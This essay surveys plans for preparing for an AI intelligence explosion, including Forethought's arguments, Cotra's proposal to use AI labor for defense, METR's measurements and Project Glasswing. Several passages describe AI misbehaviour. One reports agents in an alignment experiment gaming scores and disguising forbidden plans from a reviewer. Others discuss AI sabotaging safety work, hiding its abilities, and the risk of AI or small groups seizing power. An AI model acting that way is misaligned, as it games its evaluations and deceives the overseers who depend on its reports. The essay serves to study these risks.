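Suppose, for illustration, that 100 researchers work on a problem for five years, and AI then supplies the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. The AI would match their 500 years of combined work in about 18 days. The five-year program would therefore bring later discoveries forward by less than three weeks, though patients would benefit from any drug found in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if current trends last until AI matches human researchers, AI research effort will then be growing at least 25-fold a year, so the gap could soon be much larger than in this example.

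However, finding a drug is only part of developing one. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that AI might invent thousands of amazing drugs, but they would still need human trials and regulatory approval. A government could therefore leave the search to AI but still benefit from starting early to build the capacity to run many trials at once.

The problems posed by nanotechnology and by technologies for reshaping people's preferences can also wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these technologies to arrive late in the takeoff, when much better AI will be available to deal with them. They would still like a few people to become experts in these fields, because the technologies could affect other problems.

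Leaving work to later AI is risky because the takeoff may not happen. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible enough to prepare for. If it never happens, nobody will have done the postponed drug search.

### Problems that arrive before the AI that could solve them

Some problems may appear when AI is good enough to cause them but not yet good enough to fix them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a small group that uses AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not easily restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. They expect this danger to come before that of AI seizing power by itself, since an AI takeover is easier with the help of people who are already powerful. AI might also become able to distort public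 debate before it can help anyone govern AI that does this.

Forethought also puts highly destructive technologies in this group. With bioweapons, a terrorist needs AI that can help make a pathogen, while defenders need AI that can help stop it, as well as factories, trials and people willing to take a vaccine.

These early problems are also a reason to doubt that a misaligned superintelligence would make all other preparation pointless. An engineered pandemic two years before superintelligence would kill people whether or not the superintelligence was aligned, and could disrupt alignment work.

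Sometimes people can postpone the problem itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries agree to a fairly simple ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while. Countries could then use superintelligence to work out the harder problem of how to govern space before anybody claims other stars.

### Opportunities that close early

The best chance to influence a problem may come before the problem arises. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build during a takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. They note that the internet still depends on early decisions about its technical protocols and on Section 230, an American law about websites' liability for what users post.

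These examples show that early rules can survive decades of ordinary change, but they are weaker evidence that a rule would survive a century of change in ten years. Forethought has become cautious about space. Its *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) ranks eight projects roughly by enthusiasm and places an institute for space governance seventh. The group is much less confident that this work matters now, because space might become important only late in the takeoff.

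The last project on the list is Forethought's proposal for a coalition of researchers who would refuse to work for companies or government projects that cross agreed red lines. This project has a clearer deadline. Technical staff have a lot of influence over what AI companies do because they are hard to replace, but they will lose most of it once AI can do their jobs, so the coalition would have to form before then.

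Other opportunities close early because people and institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Officials who must make decisions during a takeoff may not have time to learn the background once it has started. If technological change had been ten times as fast in the twentieth century, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course.

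Terms of office cause a similar delay. Whoever wins the US presidency in November 2028 is due to serve until January 2033, so a takeoff that starts in the spring of 2029 and lasts three years would probably happen entirely under that president. AI could not make the next election come sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want voters, investors and employees to help put responsible leaders in power before a takeoff starts.

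Governments may also be slow to use AI's help. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that companies might hand their management over to AI quite quickly, while governments would have to worry about data privacy and procurement. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also asked whether giving AI political power would be legitimate. Wiblin suggested that Congress could sit around the clock, with members taking turns, but MacAskill doubted that this would come close to being enough.

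### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it builds superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both could accept this, because a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has built superintelligence first, it no longer has a reason to make the deal.

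Both options give the country 20% on average. The country prefers the guarantee only if each extra percentage point is worth less to it than the one before. The table shows this for three kinds of preferences, where controlling everything is worth 1 and controlling nothing is worth 0.

| How the country values a share | Sure 20% | 20% chance of everything | Smallest sure share it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
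| In proportion to its size | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| By its square root (early slices matter most) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 4% |
| By its square (dominance matters most) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 45% |

Economists use an index of relative risk aversion to measure how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The index is 0 in the first row and 0.5 in the second. In a footnote to a different argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that it is usually above 1 for individuals and that US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. With an index of 1.4, a country that expected to keep 1% if it lost the race would give up its 20% chance of everything for a sure share of about 1.6%.

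But these figures describe how people feel about their own wealth. A leader who cares most about being stronger than a rival may be closer to the third row and prefer to race. A leader in the first row might still accept the deal if the race is dangerous. If racing has a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone, a 20% chance of winning falls to 14%, and the sure 20% is better.

The other country has to agree as well. Suppose that both have the square-root preferences of the second row and that the stronger one has an 80% chance of winning. It would accept any sure share above 64%, while the weaker one would accept anything above 4%, so they have the remaining 32% to bargain over. In general, if the stronger country wins with probability *p*, the share left to bargain over is

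1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

| Stronger country's chance of winning | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 100% | None |

The opportunity therefore shrinks well before the race ends, as it becomes clearer who is ahead. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If the stronger country puts its chance of winning at 80% and the weaker one puts its own at 60%, they demand at least 64% and 36%, which add up to 100% and leave nothing to bargain over.

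Even if both sign, the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such commitments credible, and they hope AI can help. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) argues that promises can be useful even if nobody can reliably enforce them. For example, Congress could pass a law promising not to use powerful AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, by force or by superhuman persuasion, which might make the United States somewhat more likely to act accordingly. That seems plausible, and the United States would give up little by passing the law. But China would be unlikely to concede much in return for a promise it could not enforce.

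An agreement within one country is easier. Nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Later, the people who stand to gain that power will resist limits on it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader urged governments to move quickly on such "no duh" agreements. Courts and voters could help enforce them, at least while they still have power.

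### Making AI help arrive sooner

Societies can also prepare for the later response by making useful AI arrive sooner and getting people ready to use it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes which tools to develop faster and how. Some, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers, would help people see problems coming. Others would help rivals cooperate, for example by negotiating for them or by verifying treaty compliance without exposing any side's secrets. The tools closest to defense would automate AI safety research, improve information security, screen orders for dangerous viruses and detect outbreaks early.

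Developers can build these tools sooner by collecting training data and creating tests that show whether a tool works. They can also write software around an existing model to make it better at a particular task. As AI takes over more research, the leaders of AI companies will decide which projects get the most computing power, so it helps to persuade them beforehand to support these tools. Sometimes the AI is good enough and the obstacle is a clumsy interface, weak privacy protection or a lack of trust.

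Forethought argues that getting a defensive tool even slightly sooner could matter a great deal, because the tool could then arrive before the danger it is meant for. Suppose a new kind of attack becomes possible in month 20 and the defense is due in month 22. Speeding up the defense by three months would make it ready in month 19, before anyone can attack. If the defense were due in month 30, the same speed-up would cut the exposed period from ten months to seven. The speed-up helps much more in the first case if a single attack could do irreversible damage. If damage builds up steadily, it helps more in the second case, because it removes three months of exposure instead of two, so getting ahead of the attackers isn't always the best use of the effort.

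Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) explain in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* why the extra speed may not last. Companies might have built the tool almost as soon anyway, or might cut their own spending when a charity starts to pay for it. Later AI might make the same work trivially easy. New technology can also make the work useless, as deep learning did with earlier translation programs.

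Forethought thinks building a tool early can be worthwhile if early progress leads to further progress, or if the tool arrives at a crucial time, even if its advantage soon disappears. The best candidates are tools that the market neglects and work that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments. High-quality data is a safer investment than software written for one model, because the data is more likely to be useful for the next model.

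Some of these tools could also bring the takeoff closer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a negotiation tool would hardly affect the pace of AI in general, but that automating research in one field might help automate others, which they would consider a drawback. They still prefer speeding up defenses to slowing down dangerous technologies, because one group can build a useful tool without anyone else's agreement, while a delay fails if a single competitor goes ahead.

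The 2026 project list applies this test to research on the large strategic questions of a takeoff, such as which new technologies will be dangerous. Forethought thinks AI might be able to do such research three to six months earlier if people prepare by writing test questions, collecting examples of good reasoning, training managers to direct the AI and reserving future computing power. They would also need to be willing to spend far more than $100 million on running the models.

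Such preparation doesn't help if decision-makers can't use the result. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. They wanted governments to change the rules and train staff before officials urgently needed the models' advice.

### Does alignment outweigh everything else?

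The most sweeping published objection is that alignment matters so much that the other problems are a distraction. Greg Colbourn, who commented on the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence. In his view, nobody has shown that alignment is possible, so the only practical course is an enforced global ban on building superintelligence.

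Moorhouse replied that a car crash on the way to the ceremony would ruin a wedding, but a couple shouldn't spend their whole wedding budget on car safety. Colbourn thought this was a poor comparison because car crashes are unlikely. He preferred one in which half the engineers on the guest list think the groom's mission to Mars will kill him.

Moorhouse also compared someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If an extra hour of work achieves as much in either area, the first person should value work against a takeover 60 times as highly as the second does. But the first person should value other work about 0.4 times as highly as the second does, because it is useful in 40% of futures instead of 99%. At Colbourn's estimate of 90%, the ratio for other work falls to about 0.1.

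So even a very pessimistic estimate leaves the other work some value, though not much. Colbourn answered that a ban would make that work redundant. This argument is more convincing for AI rights or asteroid ownership than for pandemic defense, which could be needed before anyone builds a superintelligence. A global ban would also take years to negotiate, so Colbourn's own plan includes institutional work that can't be left to later AI.

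### Would early institutions survive?

An institution designed before the takeoff may not suit the world that follows. Ord called this problem nearsightedness, and it is worse for institutions than for masks. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen the challenges of the next hundred years, so they favor measures that improve decisions in general and narrower ones that would help in many possible futures. A country that wins overwhelming power might also ignore the treaties it signed when it was weaker.

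One way to avoid fixing the details too soon is to agree now on a trigger for later action. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest declaring that the intelligence explosion has begun when, for example, AI has automated half the labor of machine-learning researchers. Colbourn objected that it may be too late by the time anyone confirms the trigger has been met. Moorhouse agreed a simple trigger could fail against an AI that hides its abilities, but most of the commitments he had in mind were for other dangers.

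The objection is more serious the longer an arrangement has to last. A rule about who owns other star systems would have to survive the whole takeoff and long afterwards. An official trained to use AI advice, or a secure system for providing it, only has to be effective for a few critical years. Institutions for defense mostly need to last only that long, so there is a better case for building them early than for settling the long-term order of the world early.

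### Saving money for the takeoff

In 2026 MacAskill himself argued that large donors should wait and do most of their spending during the intelligence explosion. He made the argument in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode with his colleague Tom Davidson. Donors' investments might grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and they could hire AI instead of struggling to find people. In a draft, he estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, puts the right figure at 30% to 50%.

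Carol N points out that other donors' AI stock will grow in value too. In one example, a donor's billion dollars is half of this year's philanthropic funding, but after growing tenfold to ten billion, it is 1% of a trillion dollars a year. This assumes that a donor's impact depends on her share of all funding. If AI labor becomes so cheap that every dollar buys far more research, a 1% share could still achieve more than a 50% share does now.

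Carol N's stronger argument is that organizations need calendar time to find out what works, build trust and learn to handle larger sums. MacAskill similarly worries that his case could fail if good philanthropy depends on real-world learning that has to happen step by step. He also thinks the best spending now may be spending that prepares donors to spend well later.

Money is easier to save for later than most defenses because it can pay for whatever turns out to be needed. But it can't make up for a late start on work with a long lead time. A reader, Denkenberger, gave two examples of such work: growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. A donor who waits could pay AI to design the experiment or the factory in days, but the crops would still need a season to grow.

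## Using AI labor for defense during a takeoff: Ajeya Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra suggests that donors who save their money for a takeoff use it to buy huge quantities of AI labor for defense. She made the case in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026. When she recorded it, in October 2025, she was advising the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. She has since joined METR, which measures what AI models can do.

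Cotra starts from the moment when AI has automated all or nearly all AI research at a leading company. Progress that would otherwise have taken 10 to 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. AI at that point might not be very dangerous, but an uncontrollable superintelligence could follow within about 12 months. Cotra calls this period "crunch time". She wants people to use it to shift as much AI labor as possible from building better AI to protecting society from the AI that comes next.

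Some of that labor would go to alignment, with each generation of AI helping people control and align the next. Some would go to finding and patching flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers could use the same AI to find them. In biodefense, AI could help detect new pathogens and develop treatments, and robots might manufacture protective equipment if they are good enough by then. Cotra also hopes AI can improve collective decisions, for example by finding policies that large numbers of people on different sides would accept.

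Cotra admits that her plan can sound crazy because it relies on the source of the problem to solve it. But police also got the cars that made drive-by shootings possible, and computers allow both hacking and the automated monitoring that catches hackers. Cotra says the comparison has limits, because cars did not speed up every other technology or leave society only a year to adapt. Her plan is also close to what the companies already intend. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all say in their public safety plans that they will increasingly rely on AI to make later AI safe.

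Cotra wants defenders to use AI before crunch time if it can help them sooner. She focuses on crunch time because AI that is very good at AI research can also help developers fix AI's other weaknesses. For example, if the models available then are poor at biodefense, developers can use them to build one that is good at it. This would partly address Forethought's worry that some dangers may arrive before the AI that could counter them.

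### Noticing the window

The plan requires a period in which AI is very useful for defense but not yet out of control. Cotra wants that period to last at least six months or a year without any deliberate slowdown, and people have to anticipate it. If AI went from ordinary to superintelligent in days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect AI labor to defense.

AI companies usually publish test scores when they release a model. Cotra would rather have them publish their best internal scores every three months, because a company could speed up its research with a model it never releases. She also wants to know what share of a company's code changes are both written and reviewed by AI, since research is slower when people have to approve everything. She thinks test scores alone won't convince anyone, because models keep reaching the top of each test without becoming a threat to the world.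 The clearest signal would be researchers' discoveries speeding up, though it would come late.

A year after the interview, METR looked for this signal at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. An earlier METR experiment, which Cotra mentions in the interview, had found that AI made software developers slower.

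The 1.9 figure is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier research. If the factor is 1.9, a year of progress takes a little over six months. Cotra's scenario of ten years of progress in one or two would require a factor of 5 to 10, so this is an acceleration but not yet crunch time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

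It is less clear whether outsiders would notice crunch time early enough. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Cotra had argued for publishing this kind of data rather than sending it only to a government office, because an office with 10 or even 50 people might not interpret it fast enough. She also thinks a costly response would need a public debate in which known skeptics look at the data and change their minds.

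METR also reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the danger from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months after July 15. The delay did little harm in 2026, but it would use up about 60% of a six-month window.

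Measurement may also get harder as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this as a finding from METR's tests on public models.

### AI with the right skills

AI capabilities may arrive in an unlucky order. Cotra describes a scenario in which models are brilliant at AI research and bad at everything else, so people can see superintelligence coming but have no AI that can help them prepare. Wiblin and Forethought have both raised the worry that a model might be able to design viruses before any model can devise countermeasures.

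Cotra expects AI to be best at work where success can be judged quickly. A model can learn to program because the code either runs or doesn't, and to write a persuasive plan because a reader can approve it in minutes. Learning to manage thousands of people and robots through a year-long project is much harder because the feedback takes a year. She is somewhat reassured that much AI safety research looks like ordinary machine-learning research, which AI should be good at by then.

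In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were speeding up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the gain may come from better choices about what to delegate.

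The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex jobs involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Both are technical jobs at the same company, so the differences between AI research and pandemic planning could be even larger.

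A success rate of 46% is useful when a person can step in after each failure, but much less useful for long projects that nobody supervises. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row and failures are independent, agents would finish it unaided about 2% of the time, compared with 31% if they succeeded at each task 79% of the time.

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount in return for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. They said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

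Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Claude supplied some of the ratings.

### An experiment in automated alignment research

These figures cover AI research in general, but Cotra's plan depends more on whether AI can do safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults of AI models, including deception, sycophancy and helping with harmful requests.

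For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed ways to retrain a small open-weight model, and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five safety tests and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one additional safety test secret from the agents.

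The best methods reduced all ten faults and improved the scores on the hidden tests. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

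The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. But much of the advantage of cheap labor is that it allows so many attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

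A second experiment came closer to what Cotra has in mind, where each generation of AI helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a common index. During crunch time, however, the next model might be far more capable than the one that is supposed to align it.

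All of this depends on tests that show whether a fix works. Chen and colleagues warn that new kinds of misbehavior have no tests yet, and that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each trial slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

AI therefore seems close to meeting Cotra's second condition for safety work that has a good test. It is further from meeting that condition for deciding what to work on, if OpenAI's researchers are right that their agents have poor judgment. People could make the plan more realistic by building more of these tests before crunch time, because agents can improve a score only if somebody has decided what to measure.

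### Work that people can trust

A misaligned AI might do bad work on purpose. Wiblin suggested that alignment research would suffer most, since an AI that wants power has an obvious reason to sabotage it. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wants to be able to threaten people with a bioweapon later has just as much reason to do poor work on biodefense. It might also avoid making people wiser, because wiser people might realize it is misaligned.

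Cotra is fairly optimistic that people could get useful work even from early AI they don't fully trust, by monitoring it and limiting what it can do. But they would have to decide how much of its work to check. If a task takes a person ten hours and checking it takes two, then checking everything limits the speedup to five times, even if the AI works instantly. Checking one task in ten raises that limit to 50 times but leaves 90% of the work unexamined. She sees the same dilemma between slowing everything down and giving AI the power to take over.

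Honest AI can also make mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. An automated research program could repeat the same mistake throughout its work without any person or AI noticing, and people would then trust a model that is not aligned. Adding reviewers would not help much if they are copies of one model and all miss the same mistake.

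The alignment experiment provides a small test of supervision. After each run, an AI monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. This process confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these cases produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The reviewer was also the same model as the agents, and nobody knows how much cheating it missed.

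If AI turns out to be misaligned and nobody can get good work out of it, people will have to build the defenses themselves. Cotra hopes that companies would have to disclose such a failure, which might persuade governments to slow AI development. She still calls this a bad world, because a slowdown would only give people more time to work without AI's help.

### Whether companies would redirect the labor

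Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't carry it out. At crunch time, a company might have AI labor equal to 100,000 very capable people and assign only 100 of them to safety. That could be more than it had before, but little given how fast everything else would be moving. The company would also be under pressure to stay ahead of its competitors. Wiblin notes that no company has committed to redirecting a specific share of its AI labor.

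Large companies also find sudden changes hard. Cotra would like them to steadily raise the share of computing they use for safety as AI improves, so that the final increase is small, and to report how they divide human labor, AI labor and model training between safety and capability. Wiblin suggested a contract committing every company to use half its computing for safety, but Cotra expects it would raise antitrust problems. A government could require the same, but its inspectors would have to decide what counts as safety research, and few regulators have the expertise.

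Moving AI labor to defense adds defensive work and also slows the takeoff. Suppose that AI labor equal to 100,000 people would produce an uncontrollable superintelligence in 12 months if all of it worked on improving AI. Suppose also that every company moves the same share *s* to defense, the total stays constant, and progress slows in proportion. The superintelligence then arrives after 12 ÷ (1 − *s*) months, and defense receives 100,000 × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) person-years of work before that.

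| Share moved to defense | Length of the window | Defensive work done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Cotra's example) | 12 months | 100 person-years |
| 10% | 13 months | 11,000 person-years |
| 50% | 2 years | 100,000 person-years |
| 90% | 10 years | 900,000 person-years |

Raising the share of workers on defense from 50% to 90% gives defense 1.8 times as many workers and five times as long, so they produce nine times as much. The extra time matters even more for physical defenses, because a factory that takes two years to build, however good the AI is, would not be ready in the first two rows.

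The table probably overstates how much time the plan would add. If computing power limits AI research more than labor does, taking labor away slows progress less. Suppose progress depends on the square root of the labor, so that a quarter of the workers get half as much done. Redirecting 90% of the labor would then stretch the window to just over three years, and it would take 99% to reach ten. Companies that refuse to take part are a bigger problem, because the fastest of them determines how long the window lasts.

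### Slowing the transition

If there were clear warning that AI was about to go from automated research to vastly superhuman ability in 12 months, Cotra would much rather stretch that transition to ten years or more. She thinks one year is too short to get everything in order, even if the plan goes well.

Cotra prefers to move forward slowly, with many small pauses, rather than stop for a decade and then start again, because that would end with a sudden jump. She also sees a pause as a matter of degree. On the default path, nearly all AI labor goes into making better AI. A full stop would bring that share to zero, and society could choose any share in between. Sometimes it may be worth making AI a little more capable first, if the resulting model is much better at biodefense and still easy to control.

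People who favor a pause and people who favor Cotra's plan therefore disagree less than it might seem, because a pause gives defenders time and AI labor lets them do more with it. It is unclear whether anyone can bring about a slowdown, but the idea now has support inside the industry. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. That same weekend, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research.

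### Buying AI labor from outside

Foundations, charities and government agencies would have to buy their AI labor. Cotra suggested that Coefficient Giving might hold billions of dollars for crunch time and then spend them very quickly. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. At that rate, a foundation would pay about $600 million to equip 1,000 researchers working on defense for 250 working days, which is a large but affordable sum.

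However, a company far ahead of its rivals could keep its best model to itself and release something only slightly better than theirs. Cotra expects AI labor to be on sale at the start of crunch time, because the leading companies are close together and need the revenue. She is much less sure about later. When AI output doubles every six months, a company that is one month ahead leads by about 12%. If output doubles every month, it leads by 100%. Even now, the best models are not always for sale. In October, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model.

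The price could also rise beyond a foundation's means, since a company might earn more by using its chips to train the next model. Cotra proposes hedging against this by holding assets that gain value when computing becomes expensive. A foundation could buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or other companies exposed to AI. It could also buy chips, rent them out in ordinary times and take them back for crunch time.

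If the price of AI labor rises *m*-fold and a fraction *h* of the fund rises with it, the fund can buy *h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *m* of the labor it planned to buy. After a tenfold increase, a fund with no hedge could buy 10% of the planned labor, and a fund with half its money in assets that rose with the price could buy 55%. Nvidia's share price may not follow the price of computing that closely. Chips track it better, but their owner also needs a good model to run on them, and Cotra thinks foundations might have to negotiate for that in advance. A foundation without such a deal could use an open-weight model, but if open-weight models are still up to a year behind the best ones, they may date from before crunch time began.

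Foundations may also hesitate to spend heavily on AI labor. At the time of the interview, more than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money went to people's salaries. A junior employee usually proposed a grant, and up to four levels of staff had to be persuaded. Nobody would approve a billion dollars of AI labor that way. Wiblin said that in the donors' place he would dither, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing left. The officials who ordered the swine flu vaccine also risked spending money on a false alarm.

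Deciding when to spend on AI labor would be easier for a foundation that AI had already transformed, because its staff would have seen what AI can do. Cotra worries more about uneven progress, in which AI becomes excellent at mathematics or a few kinds of manufacturing but remains poor at judging grants. The staff would then have little direct experience to help them recognize when to spend. She recommends that foundations keep testing whether AI can do their grantees' work, and that they record spending on AI labor separately to see whether it is growing fast enough.

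### What to do before crunch time

Even with abundant, trustworthy AI labor, some steps would stay slow. Officials from the United States and China would probably still have to meet and ratify any agreement AI had worked out. Cotra also expects serial depth, the factor Ord was unsure about, to matter even when AI does the thinking. A hundred AIs can search together for the first insight in a proof, but none can start on the second until one of them has found the first.

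Cotra thinks people should now do the work that AI will be worst placed to do later. Her main example is physical infrastructure for biodefense, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time to build and may be needed as soon as AI can do frightening things. She also includes getting people used to the idea of a treaty to slow AI and use the computing power for defense, since it may take years before politicians would think of one in an emergency. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, she wants government agencies to start adopting AI now.

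To follow the rule, people have to predict what AI will be bad at, and those predictions soon become outdated. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour tasks almost tripled in seven months, so work that a defender chose because agents usually failed at it might have been a poor choice by the end of that period. Construction and diplomacy are safer choices than any purely intellectual task, because a smarter model does not make concrete set faster or give a parliament more days in session.

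## A head start for software defenders: Project Glasswing

Searching code for security flaws is purely intellectual work, and in 2026 AI became very good at it. That April, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better at finding and exploiting flaws than anything it had released. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a similar tool. Project Glasswing was a later response in the sense used so far, because the threat was visible and AI did much of the work. Its success depended on whether the organizations could finish the repairs before attackers caught up.

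### Why a head start runs out

Glasswing's head start is an example of what Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why such a buffer always ends. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But the price of any fixed capability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid, falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

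She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

A simple formula shows how the length of the buffer depends on the fall in price. Let *C* be the cost of the capability when it first appears, *B* the amount an attacker can spend, and *k* the factor by which the price falls each year. The attacker can afford the capability after

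log(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ log(*k*) years

Suppose, for illustration, that the capability first costs $100 million and the attacker has $1 million.

| How fast the price falls | Time until the attacker can afford it |
|---|---|
| Tenfold every two years | 4 years |
| Tenfold every year | 2 years |
| Tenfold every six months | 1 year |
| Tenfold every month | 2 months |

The first row is roughly the fall in price that Bernardi and colleagues cited for GPT-3. The buffer shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, but the time a hospital needs to install an update may not shrink at all. The formula also overstates the buffer, because an attacker who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to pay for training it.

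Toner wants to lengthen the buffer at both ends. Companies can extend it by keeping new models private for a while and delaying openly available versions. Forecasters can start it earlier by predicting a dangerous capability before any model has it. She wants society to use the time for large projects, such as helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building new AI tools into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

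She does not promise that this will work. If AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she thinks our chances are poor. The buffer could also end suddenly if somebody discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Some people hope to avoid the problem by always defending with a newer model than attackers have. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, but only as part of a wider effort. A reader of her essay added that "automation isn't automatic", meaning that defenders have to prepare before they can use a better model.

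### From discovery to repair

Glasswing's partners searched their own code for flaws. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers and whose code anyone can read and use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, gave the first results. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

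For the open-source projects, Anthropic published figures for each step on the way to a repair.

| Step, as of May 22 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that Mythos Preview rated serious | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 |
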